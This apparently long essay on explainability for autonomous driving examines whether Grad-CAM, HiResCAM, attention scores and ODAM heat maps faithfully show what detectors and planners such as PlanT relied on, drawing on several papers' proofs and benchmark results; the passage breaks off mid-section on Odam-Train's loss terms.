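The importance scores come from PlanT, a transformer-based planner (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022). PlanT works from a list of boxes seen from above and has no access to the camera image. In its standard form, the list gives the position, heading, width, length and speed of every vehicle within 30 metres, and two more boxes mark the next stretch of the route. PlanT uses this list to predict four points for the car to drive through. It learned to do this by imitating a rule-based driver that had access to the simulator's exact data.

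PlanT's transformer has an extra summary element that collects information from all the boxes, and PlanT predicts the path from that element. Renz and colleagues calculate each vehicle's relevance score by adding up the attention weights that the summary element gives it over all the layers. AVL's version outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each vehicle in the car's lane or an adjacent one.

Attention weights can be poor explanations, so Renz and colleagues tested PlanT's. They had PlanT pick the most relevant vehicle in the scene, then let the rule-based driver drive while seeing only that vehicle. If PlanT picks badly, the driver is likely to run into something it can't see.

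With PlanT's picks, the driver kept 96.82% of its normal driving score, which combines the distance covered with penalties for collisions and other infractions. When the driver saw only the nearest vehicle, it kept 29.13%. They also tried a convolutional planner, PlanCNN, and ranked vehicles by how far its planned path moved when they deleted each one. With those picks, the driver kept 82.83%.

This is good evidence that PlanT's attention finds the vehicles that matter for driving safely. It's weaker evidence about why PlanT chose a particular path, because the rule-based driver did all the driving in the test. The test also counted only the top-ranked vehicle, so it doesn't show whether a car with a score of 0.5 mattered more than one with 0.3. PlanT also made some mistakes. In one example, it gave the most attention to a car close behind and missed the one that mattered.

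The check at AVL was much easier to pass. Ünal and colleagues looked at the scores during lane keeping and lane changing in CARLA and found that they matched expectations. During lane keeping, for instance, nearby vehicles in adjacent lanes got high scores and more distant ones got lower scores. A formula based only on distance would produce the same pattern, but picking the nearest vehicle did very poorly in the test by Renz and colleagues.

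A scene where the nearest cars aren't the most relevant ones would have been more informative. Renz and colleagues show one in which two nearby cars are pulling away fast, and PlanT gives the most attention to a car behind them that PlanT would hit if it didn't brake.

The scores also leave out everyone who isn't in a vehicle. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) point out in *PlanT 2.0* that the original PlanT ignores pedestrians. If a pedestrian stepped out between two vans, AVL's heat map might highlight their head and shoulders, but Object-Level Attention would give them no score.

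### What reaches the planner

Modules other than PlanT drive the car in AVL's system. The XAI Planner chooses manoeuvres such as yielding, changing lane or adjusting speed, and another module turns the choice into a path and a speed.

| Output of the interpreter | Who or what receives it |
| --- | --- |
| Predicted movements of other vehicles, with an estimate of risk | XAI Planner |
| Importance score for each vehicle | XAI Planner |
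| Grad-CAM heat map | Developers and users |

*Açıklanabilir Yapay Zeka Katmanlı V-Model Otonom Sürüş Yazılım Mimarisi* (Yazar, Ağın and colleagues, 2023) presents AVL's earlier design for the system, which had a similar division. The interpreter sent predictions and risk estimates to the planner and showed the driver or developers a "focus map" of the objects that contributed most.

The importance scores can therefore affect a decision, although Ünal and colleagues don't explain how the planner uses them or compare its driving with and without them. A high score shows that PlanT gave a vehicle a lot of attention, but the XAI Planner might still ignore it.

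The heat maps can't affect a decision, which is normal for an explanation made after the fact. But this means they can help explain a manoeuvre only if the detector they describe contributed to it.

It isn't clear that the detector contributed to the driving decisions. PlanT needs each vehicle's speed, heading and distance, but Faster R-CNN outputs only a label, a score and a flat box in the image, so at least some of PlanT's input must come from elsewhere. The other sources in AVL's system include CARLA's virtual sensors and radio messages in which other vehicles share their position and speed. These feed a model of the surroundings, which supplies Object-Level Attention with its data. Ünal and colleagues don't specify whether Faster R-CNN's boxes also go into that model. If the boxes don't, the heat maps explain a network that didn't affect the driving.

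### Why a detection map can't explain a lane change

Suppose that the boxes do reach the planner. The self-driving car is behind a slow lorry on a road with two lanes in each direction. A white car parked at a petrol station beside the road appears large and well lit, and Faster R-CNN detects it with a score of 0.99. The lorry is in shadow and gets 0.85. The left lane is empty, so the self-driving car uses it to overtake the lorry.

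The planner would have changed lane whether or not the white car was there, so the car's heat map explains nothing about the manoeuvre, even if it faithfully shows that the wheels and windscreen raised the "car" score. After rescaling, the white car may also look just as red as the lorry.

The chain rule shows what is missing. For simplicity, suppose the planner receives one number $d_n$ about each object $n$, and write $u$ for how far left it steers. If every step were differentiable, the effect of the detector's features $A$ on the steering would be

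$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial A} = \sum_n \frac{\partial u}{\partial d_n}\,\frac{\partial d_n}{\partial A}.$$

A heat map of one detection uses the second factor, the effect of the features on that object's number. It leaves out the first factor, how much the planner's steering depends on the object. For the white car the first factor is zero, so nothing in its heat map contributed to the steering.

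The first factor could be zero for the lorry if $d_n$ is the class score that the heat map explains. A planner that accepts every detection above 0.5 will treat a lorry scored at 0.85 the same as one scored at 0.95. The lorry's position and speed affect the planner's decision much more.

Speed is a particular problem for the heat map because Faster R-CNN processes a single frame. The same frame could show the lorry doing 60 km/h or 100 km/h, and the box, score and heat map would be identical. The planner overtakes the slower lorry but stays in its lane behind the faster one, so the heat map can't explain why the car changed lane.

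The empty lane was also part of the reason. If another car had been coming up fast on the left, the planner would have waited. But when the rear camera shows an empty lane, there is no detection to make a heat map of.

The maps would be more useful when the detector makes a mistake. If the car brakes hard on an empty road after Faster R-CNN detects a pedestrian, the false detection may be the whole reason. The engineer would still have to confirm that the planner reacted to it, but a heat map of the "person" score could then help find what caused the false detection, such as a poster or a shadow. I think this is the best case for maps like AVL's, but it depends on their faithfulness, which Ünal and colleagues haven't tested.

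### Removing objects and planning again

A more direct way to explain the lane change is to delete one object at a time from the planner's input and run the planner again. If the car stays in its lane when the lorry is deleted, but still changes lane when the white car is deleted, then the lorry was a reason for the manoeuvre and the white car wasn't.

Gerstenecker and colleagues used this approach on PlanT 2.0, an updated planner that does take pedestrians and stop signs into account. They edited scenes in CARLA by hand and watched how the planned path changed. In one scene, roadworks blocked the car's lane. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planned path still swerved as if the car's own lane were blocked. When they left the warning sign in the car's lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner didn't react to the sign. It had apparently learned a fixed response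 to the cones, largely regardless of where they stood.

An attention score might have been high for the roadworks in the original scene, which would have reassured an engineer. Only moving the roadworks showed that the planner had swerved for a bad reason.

Some causes of a driving decision don't correspond to any single object. In scenes with an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic, the planner should wait. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car on the spot, and at around 10 to 15 degrees the predicted speed jumped to that of regular driving, even though the traffic was still coming. The rule-based driver that PlanT 2.0 imitates pulls out only when the road is free, so in the training data a car at an angle almost always had a clear road. A heat map or a list of vehicle scores cannot show that the cause was the car's own angle.

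These experiments gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so they don't cover detector errors. But AVL's system also runs in CARLA, where deleting a lorry is easy, so Ünal and colleagues could run the same kind of test on the XAI Planner. They don't report one. The final version of *XAI-Interpreter*, published in *Engineering Proceedings* on 7 November 2025, has the same results as the conference manuscript and lists tests with hardware and real vehicles as future work. AVL doesn't seem to have published a follow-up.

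### PRIMEDrive-CoT and the claim of validation

Mandalika, V and Nambiar (2025), in *PRIMEDrive-CoT*, make a stronger claim for their Grad-CAM maps. Their system detects objects in three dimensions with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It then models how the objects might affect one another, chooses a speed and a path, and writes a short reason, such as that a nearby pedestrian makes the risk high. It presents this text with Grad-CAM maps laid over the camera images.

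The maps highlight vehicles ahead, pedestrians and obstacles at intersections. Mandalika and colleagues report that the highlighted areas shift with decisions such as braking for a pedestrian, and conclude that the maps "validate the reasoning behind decisions."

Their own results undermine this. When they removed the camera images from the system, every detection figure stayed the same, including an accuracy of 89.39%, an IoU of 0.78 and an average error of 3.7 degrees in the direction an object faced. Mandalika and colleagues explain that the system uses the camera images for verification, not prediction. If so, nothing in the camera image can have caused the car to brake, and a heat map over that image can't show why it braked.

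Elsewhere, they describe a detector that merges lidar and camera features before it predicts any boxes, which is hard to reconcile with results that are identical to two decimal places. The experiment also covered only detection, so it doesn't completely rule out that the images affected the choice of speed or path. But if the images did affect that choice, the system was using them for prediction after all.

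The maps could match the decisions without any causal link between them. When a pedestrian walks into the road, the lidar detector finds them and the car brakes. The network that processes the camera image also responds to the pedestrian, so the map turns red there and would match the decision just as well if the written reason were wrong.

The maps can validate the car's reasoning only if they look different when the reasoning is bad. Suppose the car brakes because of a false lidar detection while a real pedestrian stands safely on the pavement. A map that highlighted the pedestrian would make the braking look sensible and hide the error. Mandalika and colleagues don't test a case like this, and they give no figure for how closely the maps follow the decisions.

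The system also calculates a risk score for each object, which Mandalika and colleagues use to decide which objects deserve priority. The formula is

$$R = e^{-d/\lambda},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object's nearest lidar point and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the risk falls with distance. Since $R$ always falls as $d$ grows, this ranks objects by distance alone. It would give two nearby cars that are speeding away a higher risk than the slower car behind them that the driver is about to hit.

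Mandalika and colleagues also suggest that the maps help people check detections when an object is partly hidden or the lidar data are noisy. Using a camera image for this is reasonable, but the plain image with the detected box drawn on it would probably work just as well.

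## A proof that Grad-CAM can mark places the network did not use

Neither AVL nor the PRIMEDrive-CoT team tested whether their heat maps mark the places the network used. For one family of networks, this can be checked without an experiment, because the class score is a sum with one term for each place in the feature map, and a heat map can be compared with those terms. Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin made this comparison in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and showed that Grad-CAM can put heat on places that added nothing to the score.

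Grad-CAM can mark places the network did not use because it averages the gradients within each channel. An alternative, HiResCAM, uses element-wise weighting, multiplying each feature value by its own gradient before adding up the channels.

### The proof

The proof covers networks whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. That layer multiplies every feature value by a separate learned weight and adds up the results:

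$$y = b + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^k_{ij}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Here $y$ is the raw score of the class, $w^k_{ij}$ is the weight for channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $b$ is a constant that is the same for every image. Raising $A^k_{ij}$ slightly raises $y$ by $w^k_{ij}$ times as much, so the gradient is simply the weight. Putting the gradient in place of the weight gives

$$y = b + \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}, \qquad H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

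$H$ is the HiResCAM map before its negative values are removed. Setting all the features at location $(i,j)$ to zero would lower the score by exactly $H_{ij}$.

Grad-CAM replaces the weights of each channel with their average, and the match is gone. Write $L_{ij}$ for the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU. Over the whole grid of $Z$ places, the two maps differ in total by

$$\sum_{i,j} H_{ij} - \sum_{i,j} L_{ij} = Z\sum_k \mathrm{cov}(w^k, A^k),$$

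where the covariance is taken across places. It is positive for a channel if the network gives the channel's pattern more weight in the places where the pattern appears. If every channel has the same weight everywhere, the covariances are zero and the two maps are identical.

In the earlier row of four cells, the near car's cell had a value of 4 in channel 1 and a gradient of 0.8, and their product is 3.2. The gradients at the other three cells were all zero. The HiResCAM map is therefore [3.2, 0, 0, 0], whereas the Grad-CAM map was [0.8, 0, 0.6, 0]. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM values add up to only 1.0, which leaves 2.2 of the near car's score unexplained, and Grad-CAM also gives 0.6 to a car that contributed nothing to that score.

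Averaging can also make Grad-CAM show evidence against an object as evidence for it. Suppose a channel responds to leg shapes. Legs in the lower half of a box suggest a pedestrian, with a weight of 0.6, and legs in the upper half suggest a badly placed box, with a weight of −0.2. Grad-CAM uses the average weight, 0.2, in both halves. A leg shape with a value of 5 in the upper half lowers the "person" score by 1, but Grad-CAM adds 1 to the map there.

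### How much the maps differ on photographs

Draelos and Carin trained two classifiers on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, each ending in one fully connected layer so that the proof applies. They measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each map and the true contributions.

HiResCAM necessarily had a distance of zero for all 20 classes, since the true contributions are the HiResCAM map. The Grad-CAM distances averaged 0.72 for cars with one network and 1.05 with the other, 0.95 and 1.08 for people, and 2.80 and 3.03 for aeroplanes. If both maps run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 could mean that one cell is completely wrong or that 25 cells are each off by 0.2. The distance doesn't show which, although the first error would mislead an engineer much more than the second.

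The individual examples are more worrying. In one photograph, the Grad-CAM map suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM showed that it had also used other parts of the picture. So averaging can hide a reliance on the background as well as falsely suggest one. On chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, although according to HiResCAM the network had predicted them from the lungs.

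Draelos and Carin also asked online workers to compare the maps from one of the classifiers. The workers saw 250 pairs side by side, without knowing which method had produced which map, and five of them answered each question. These are the results for the two classes that matter most on a road (the remaining workers saw no difference):

| Judgement | Person: Grad-CAM | Person: HiResCAM | Car: Grad-CAM | Car: HiResCAM |
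| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bigger | 52% | 36% | 51% | 36% |
| Smoother or rounder | 68% | 25% | 63% | 24% |
| More focused on the object | 65% | 22% | 52% | 38% |

The Grad-CAM maps from this network also overlapped better with hand-drawn outlines than the HiResCAM maps did, with an average IoU for cars of 34.1% compared with 27.8%. Someone choosing between the two methods by eye would probably pick Grad-CAM, even though it is provably less faithful for networks of this kind.

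### A network that cannot use the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the same fault on a network that cannot use part of its last feature map. The network is a classifier much like VGG-16, and the map is a 14 by 14 grid. They fixed at zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of the grid to the next layer, then trained the network on ImageNet.

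Nine rows out of 14 is 64% of the grid, but the network is blind to a smaller share of the photograph, because the top five rows draw on large patches of the image that reach well below them. Tracing these patches back through the network shows that only the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, can't affect any score. The classifier still worked well, with a top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among its five best guesses) of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the blind spot.

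Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test pictures. Each picture had one animal at the top and another of the same species in the dead zone. They spliced the first set together from ImageNet photographs and produced the second with an image generator. To score a heat map, they took the square root of the summed squares of the heat values in the dead zone and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A map with equal heat everywhere would score about 49 percent.

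| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted an animal that could not affect the network's output. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did so even though they don't use gradients. Score-CAM masks the image and Ablation-CAM switches off a channel, and each records the change in score, but both still apply a single weight per channel across the whole grid.

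The test pictures were chosen to make Grad-CAM mark places the network did not use. A second animal of the same species in the dead zone activates the same channels as the first, whereas an empty lawn there would presumably have received less heat. But a street with ten cars resembles these pictures, because it also contains several objects of the same kind.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about untrained networks with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. If the network has more than 20 filters and random weights, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero wherever the image isn't black, including in the half that the network can't use. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment on the trained network. With random weights, the sum at each place is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average must be positive once the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero.

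HiResCAM's map is also misleading here, because the proof covers the cells of the feature map, not the pixels displayed under them. HiResCAM left the bottom 61% of the picture blank, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the score. The strip in between, about 82 pixel rows, could affect the score through cells higher up, whose input patches extend down into it.

In one example from driving, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) studied a network that labels every pixel of a road scene (*Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*). With averaged gradients, nearly every pixel in one frame seemed to contribute to the "road marks" label. Element-wise weighting gave a more sensible map. However, they warn that a sensible-looking map doesn't prove that its values add up to the score, and in their network the values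 generally don't.

### Which Faster R-CNN heads meet the conditions

The head of Faster R-CNN turns the pooled features of one proposal into class scores. Whether the proof applies depends on the number and type of layers in the head.

The head in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* flattens the 7-by-7 grid with its 256 channels into 12,544 numbers. It passes them through two fully connected layers of 1,024 units, each followed by a ReLU, and a last layer then computes the scores. The VGG-16 version has the same structure with larger layers. Because of the ReLUs, the score is not a plain weighted sum of the features.

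Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that in a ReLU network, the inputs multiplied by their gradients add up to the output minus a term that comes from the biases, the constants that each unit adds. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), which introduced XGrad-CAM, applies the same identity to feature maps. The bias term changes from image to image because a unit's bias counts only when the unit is active.

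For example, suppose the "person" score is the output of one hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + c - 3)$, where $a$ is a head feature and $c$ a shoulder feature. Both features are 2, so the score is 1. The score's gradient with respect to each is 1, so element-wise weighting gives the head and the shoulders 2 each. If a lamp post hid the head, the unit would output 0 and the score would fall by 1, half the value the map gives the head.

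The map can also miss an input that the output depends on. Srinivas and Fleuret use the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The output is 1 and small changes to $x$ don't affect it, so the gradient is zero and the map is blank. But setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output to 0. A detector's response to a pedestrian's head might level off in the same way when its confidence is very high, and the head would then stay dark in the heat map.

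Element-wise weighting still leaves the far car blank with this head because the gradients outside the proposal are zero. HiResCAM also left the masked classifier's dead zone blank, even though that classifier had three fully connected layers. But the extra layers remove the guarantee that each value on the map equals its cell's contribution, so 3.2 might no longer be what the near car's cell contributed.

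Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with a full guarantee for every architecture. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of this family of methods, reports that the field still lacks a rule that is faithful and sharp, takes little compute, and works on any model.

A second kind of head does meet the conditions. In Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.modeling.roi_heads.roi_heads*, one head for ResNet backbones runs the last group of convolutional layers on each proposal's pooled features. It then averages each channel over the grid and applies a single linear layer:

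$$y = b + \sum_k w_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}.$$

The gradient is the same at every place, so averaging it across places does not change it, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. Before the negative values are removed, the map contains the exact contribution of each cell to the raw score, and rescaling changes only the units.

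The ambiguity about AVL's "last convolutional layer" therefore matters. If that layer was in a head of this second kind, and Ünal and colleagues explained the raw score of one box, their maps were exact inside the box, up to the ReLU. If it was in the backbone, the maps could have highlighted the wrong car.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that this exactness requires a layer that feeds the averaging step directly. Liu and colleagues instead took the features from the backbone, so RoI pooling and several convolutional layers come between those features and the averaging step.

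Dropping the negative values also loses information. If the cells in favour of "person" add up to 4.5 and the cells against it add up to −2.5, the map shows only the 4.5. It would look the same if no cells counted against "person".

Nor does an exact value for a cell pin down the pixels, because each cell still draws on a larger patch of the image.

### The case for averaging anyway

The best defence of Grad-CAM is that gradients at single places are noisy and an engineer tracing a fault needs only a rough idea of where to look.

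*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, supports this with an experiment in which a classifier learned to rely on a small marker planted in the corner of its training images. The classifier was 98.0% accurate with the marker and only 63.0% without it. On marked images, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell on the marker, compared with 96% of the time for a map of the gradients at each pixel. On unmarked images, the hottest point still fell in that corner 92% of the time for Grad-CAM and 56% for the pixel map. The book attributes the difference to Grad-CAM's pooling of gradients, which smooths out the noise.

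Grad-CAM found the shortcut, which is what an engineer would want it to do. But the comparison doesn't show that averaging is better than element-wise weighting. The pixel map is noisy partly because it goes back to the individual pixels, whereas HiResCAM, which uses element-wise weighting, stops at the same coarse grid as Grad-CAM.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues made the fairer comparison. They treat the gradients as a table with a row for each place and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM keeps only a flat pattern across the places and HiResCAM keeps everything. Their own method keeps the few strongest patterns and discards the rest as a kind of smoothing. On PASCAL VOC photographs, they measured how much more heat fell inside the object's box than chance would put there (1 means no better than chance), and ran deletion and insertion tests on 180 of the images:

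| Method, at a single layer | Heat in the box, relative to chance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 1.53 | 0.361 | 0.837 |
| Strongest patterns only | 1.72 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| HiResCAM | 1.63 | 0.341 | 0.854 |

Some smoothing helped the heat land on the object, but the unsmoothed gradients did best on both tests of faithfulness. Grad-CAM came last in every column, but only narrowly on deletion and insertion. For these classifiers, the choice of method had a fairly small effect on how well the map predicted changes in the score.

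The two maps are sometimes almost the same. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found them strikingly similar on a MobileNetV2 classifier, perhaps because such networks usually average their last features. Grad-CAM also ranked pixels far better than chance in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), where removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order left an area of 0.081 under the score curve, compared with 0.211 for a random order (lower is better).

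A rough map may well be enough to suggest that a detector is reacting to a poster or a shadow, provided somebody then tests the idea, as the researchers did with the pictures of doctors and nurses. But it is poor at showing which of two neighbouring pedestrians produced a score. Grad-CAM is harder to defend in the potted plant example, because the map looked fine and would have given an engineer no reason to investigate.

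Speed is no reason to prefer Grad-CAM either, since both methods need one forward and one backward pass, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found no meaningful difference in running time. An engineer can compute both maps from the same gradients and see where they differ. If the far car is red in the Grad-CAM map and blank in the other, the heat there comes from Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients.

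## ODAM: a separate heat map for each detected object

Draelos and Carin designed HiResCAM for classifiers, but its element-wise weighting matters even more for a detector, because an engineer needs to know which car or pedestrian a map belongs to. In 2023, Zhao and Chan introduced ODAM (Object Detector Activation Maps), which applies this weighting to detectors after smoothing the gradients. It produces a separate map for each detected object, or even for each edge of the object's box.

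### How ODAM weights the features

Let $Y^{(p)}$ be any number the detector computes for detection $p$, such as its "car" score or the position of its left edge. With $A^k$ for channel $k$ of the feature map, ODAM computes

$$w_k^{(p)} = \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y^{(p)}}{\partial A^k}\Big), \qquad H^{(p)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^{(p)} \circ A^k\Big).$$

$\Phi$ is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each gradient with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and $\circ$ means multiplying cell by cell. The formula would give HiResCAM without the blur, and Grad-CAM with a blur that weighted every cell in the grid equally.

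Zhao and Chan blur the gradients because gradients at single cells are noisy. The blur scales with the object's size on the feature map, so a nearby lorry gets a wider blur than a distant pedestrian.

In the earlier row of four cells, the near car's score had gradients of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 for channel 1. A small blur with a weight of one half for each cell and one quarter for each neighbour changes these to 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. The channel's values are 4, 0, 3 and 0, so the near car gets 1.6 and the far car gets 0, whereas the far car got 75% of the maximum in the Grad-CAM map. If the far car were in the cell next to the near car, it would get 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, or 38% of the maximum, even though the gradient there was zero before the blur. ODAM can therefore spread heat between pedestrians who stand close together, but not between those on opposite sides of the street.

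The blur also removes the guarantee that HiResCAM has on networks with one linear layer, because ODAM's blurred values no longer add up to the score.

Class maps are usually hottest in the middle of the object, and the map for each edge is usually hottest on that side of the object. For a zebra, the map for the right edge highlighted the right-hand parts of the animal. The maps also depend on the detector. Several detectors found the same person and dog with high confidence, but their maps looked different, although the person's right arm and the dog's head were important in all of them.

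An ODAM map takes about 2 milliseconds to compute. D-RISE, which masks the image thousands of times, takes about three minutes per image, so ODAM is much more practical for a frame with dozens of pedestrians.

### Tests on FCOS

Zhao and Chan ran most of their tests on the one-stage detector FCOS with FPN features. They used photographs of everyday scenes from the standard MS COCO dataset and explained only objects that FCOS had located almost perfectly (an IoU above 0.9). Their deletion test replaced the deleted pixels with random values and measured the percentage of the detection's confidence that remained, averaged over the steps. Their insertion test started from an empty image. They also ran the pointing game on CrowdHuman, a set of crowd photographs with about 23 people in each.

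| Method (FCOS) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game, COCO boxes | Pointing game, CrowdHuman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 26.7% | 15.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 92.52 | 36.18 | 26.6% | 15.4% |
| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 91.9% | 95.5% |

When the software removed pixels in Grad-CAM's order, the detector kept on average 93% of its confidence in the object the map was supposed to explain, compared with 73% for ODAM's order. ODAM's lead over D-RISE on deletion was less than one point, so it clearly outperformed only the two class-specific methods on this test.

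In *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map*, Xia, Zhao and Chan (2025) later tested how removing a heat map's hottest pixels affects the scores of both the explained object and the other objects in the image. They used COCO photographs in which FCOS had found several objects, and removed pixels in ten steps, hottest first, up to an area equal to the explained object's box. When they used Grad-CAM's map, the explained object kept an average of 94.9% of its score, while the other objects kept 89.5%. The Grad-CAM map for one object therefore highlighted pixels that mattered more to the other objects than to that one. When they used ODAM's map, the explained object kept 61.3% and the others 96.1%.

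Zhao and Chan also measured how much heat leaks onto objects other than the one being explained. On COCO, 77.0% of Grad-CAM's heat inside objects' boxes was in the boxes of other objects, compared with 34.8% of ODAM's. When they used the objects' outlines instead of boxes, Grad-CAM's figure fell only to 72.7%, but ODAM's fell to 19.5%, so much of ODAM's apparent leakage was probably overlap between the boxes. In the crowd photographs, where they had only boxes, the figures were 91.4% for Grad-CAM and 56.9% for ODAM.

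### Tests on Faster R-CNN

There is less evidence for Faster R-CNN than for FCOS. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, Zhao and Chan explained only the highest-scoring detection in each image. ODAM scored 26.0 on deletion, compared with 60.4 for Grad-CAM, 58.0 on insertion, compared with 11.4, and 98.8% on the pointing game, compared with 63.1%. They also used ODAM to remove duplicate boxes in crowds and published some example maps. They ran the COCO tests, the leakage measurements and the user studies only on FCOS.

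The highest-scoring detection is likely to be an easy one. In a driving frame, it would often be a large, nearby car rather than a pedestrian half hidden behind a car's bonnet.

The pointing game is also too easy for ODAM on this detector. A detection's gradients are zero outside its proposal, so element-wise weighting keeps almost all the heat inside the proposal, whatever the detector used there. Deletion and insertion are better evidence, and ODAM's lead over Grad-CAM on both was larger than on FCOS.

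The PASCAL VOC comparison included BBAM, an earlier method that learns a small mask over the image for each detection. BBAM did almost as well as ODAM on deletion (27.5) and somewhat worse on insertion (48.7). Its maps are sparser than ODAM's. On a horse's head, BBAM highlighted only the ears and mouth, while ODAM also highlighted the nose, jawline, eyes and forehead. BBAM took 81 seconds per detection, compared with 0.21 seconds for ODAM on the same hardware.

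### Finding one person in a crowd

In a user study, Zhao and Chan showed people CrowdHuman photographs with a heat map and asked them to draw a box around the person they thought the detector had found. Ten people per method answered 15 questions each. Someone who did not know which method had produced each map then checked the boxes.

People picked the right person 14.2% of the time with Grad-CAM maps, 60.7% with D-RISE and 94.0% with ODAM. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.7, 2.4 and 4.6, respectively.

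Suppose a car brakes at a busy crossing, and an engineer wants to know what made the detector find a child stepping off the kerb. If the crossing is like these crowds, the engineer would match a Grad-CAM map to the wrong pedestrian about six times out of seven, but would rarely make this mistake with ODAM. After a wrong match, the engineer might attribute the child's detection to something about an unrelated adult on the pavement, such as a rucksack.

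The driving software already knows which box it is explaining, and can draw that box on the photograph. A heat map that coloured the whole box red would probably do as well as ODAM in this study. The 94.0% shows that ODAM's maps belong to the right person, but not whether the detector used that person's head, legs or the stripes under their feet.

On the same set of photographs, the hottest point in D-RISE's heat map fell inside the right person's box only 1.5% of the time, yet people found the right person in 60.7% of cases. They may have relied on the overall spread of the heat instead of its peak.

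Two further surveys were about trust. In one, 40 people ranked four maps of the same detection by how reasonable each seemed as an explanation of how the detector had found the object. This ranking measures the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness. ODAM came first 53.8% of the time, D-RISE 35.1% and Grad-CAM 3.9%.

The other survey compared ODAM maps from two versions of FCOS, with mean average precisions of 42.3% and 36.6%. People found the better detector's map more trustworthy in 38.2% of cases and the worse detector's in 28.6%. They could only weakly tell which detector was better, even with maps they liked.

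### Explaining false detections

Zhao and Chan used ODAM to investigate several mistakes. In one photograph, a person is fixing a wheel on the ground near two parked motorcycles. The detector found the person but also reported a motorcycle in the same place. The heat map for this false detection highlighted parts of the two motorcycles, and they concluded that the detector had combined them into a third motorcycle where the person was.

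An error like this could be serious on the road, because a planner given the label "motorcycle" for a person kneeling beside a vehicle might predict that the person will pull away at speed.

In another photograph, the detector correctly reported a bed, based on its cushion. It also reported a bench, and the map for "bench" highlighted the long metal frame at the end of the bed.

Both explanations are plausible. A quick test would be to paint over the parked motorcycles or the bed frame and see whether the false detection disappears, but Zhao and Chan don't report doing this.

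With Faster R-CNN, the motorcycle error would also be much harder to diagnose from the map. ODAM would put almost all the heat on the person, even if pixels from the parked motorcycles had affected the features there. Xia and colleagues found that their ODAM-based maps for Faster R-CNN were rectangular and stayed inside the detection boxes. The bench error would be easier to diagnose, because the metal frame is presumably inside the box.

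There is some evidence that ODAM is less reliable when the detector makes a mistake. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, tested ODAM and Grad-CAM on 200 objects that DETR, a transformer-based detector, had located correctly but labelled wrongly. ODAM scored 0.413 on insertion, below Grad-CAM's 0.463. It did better on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.243 compared with 0.286.

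They also show a dog that a detector mistook for a bird, apparently because of the sky behind it. ODAM highlighted the dog's body and largely missed the sky. They argue that such methods rate each part of the image separately and so miss evidence that counts only in combination. A patch of sky alone doesn't look like a bird, but sky around an animal might be enough to change the label. Their own method starts with an empty image and adds patches one group at a time, choosing those that best restore the detection. It marked the sky as well.

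### Training a detector to give separate maps

ODAM maps still spill onto neighbours when people overlap. Zhao and Chan tried to reduce this with Odam-Train, which adds two penalties to the detector's training. For each real object, it takes the map $H_{\text{best}}$ of the box that fits the object best and compares it with the maps of other boxes:

$$L_{\text{con}} = \sum_n -\log \cos(H_{\text{best}}, H_n), \qquad L_{\text{sep}} = \sum_m -\log\big(1 - \cos(H_{\text{best}}, H_m)\big).$$

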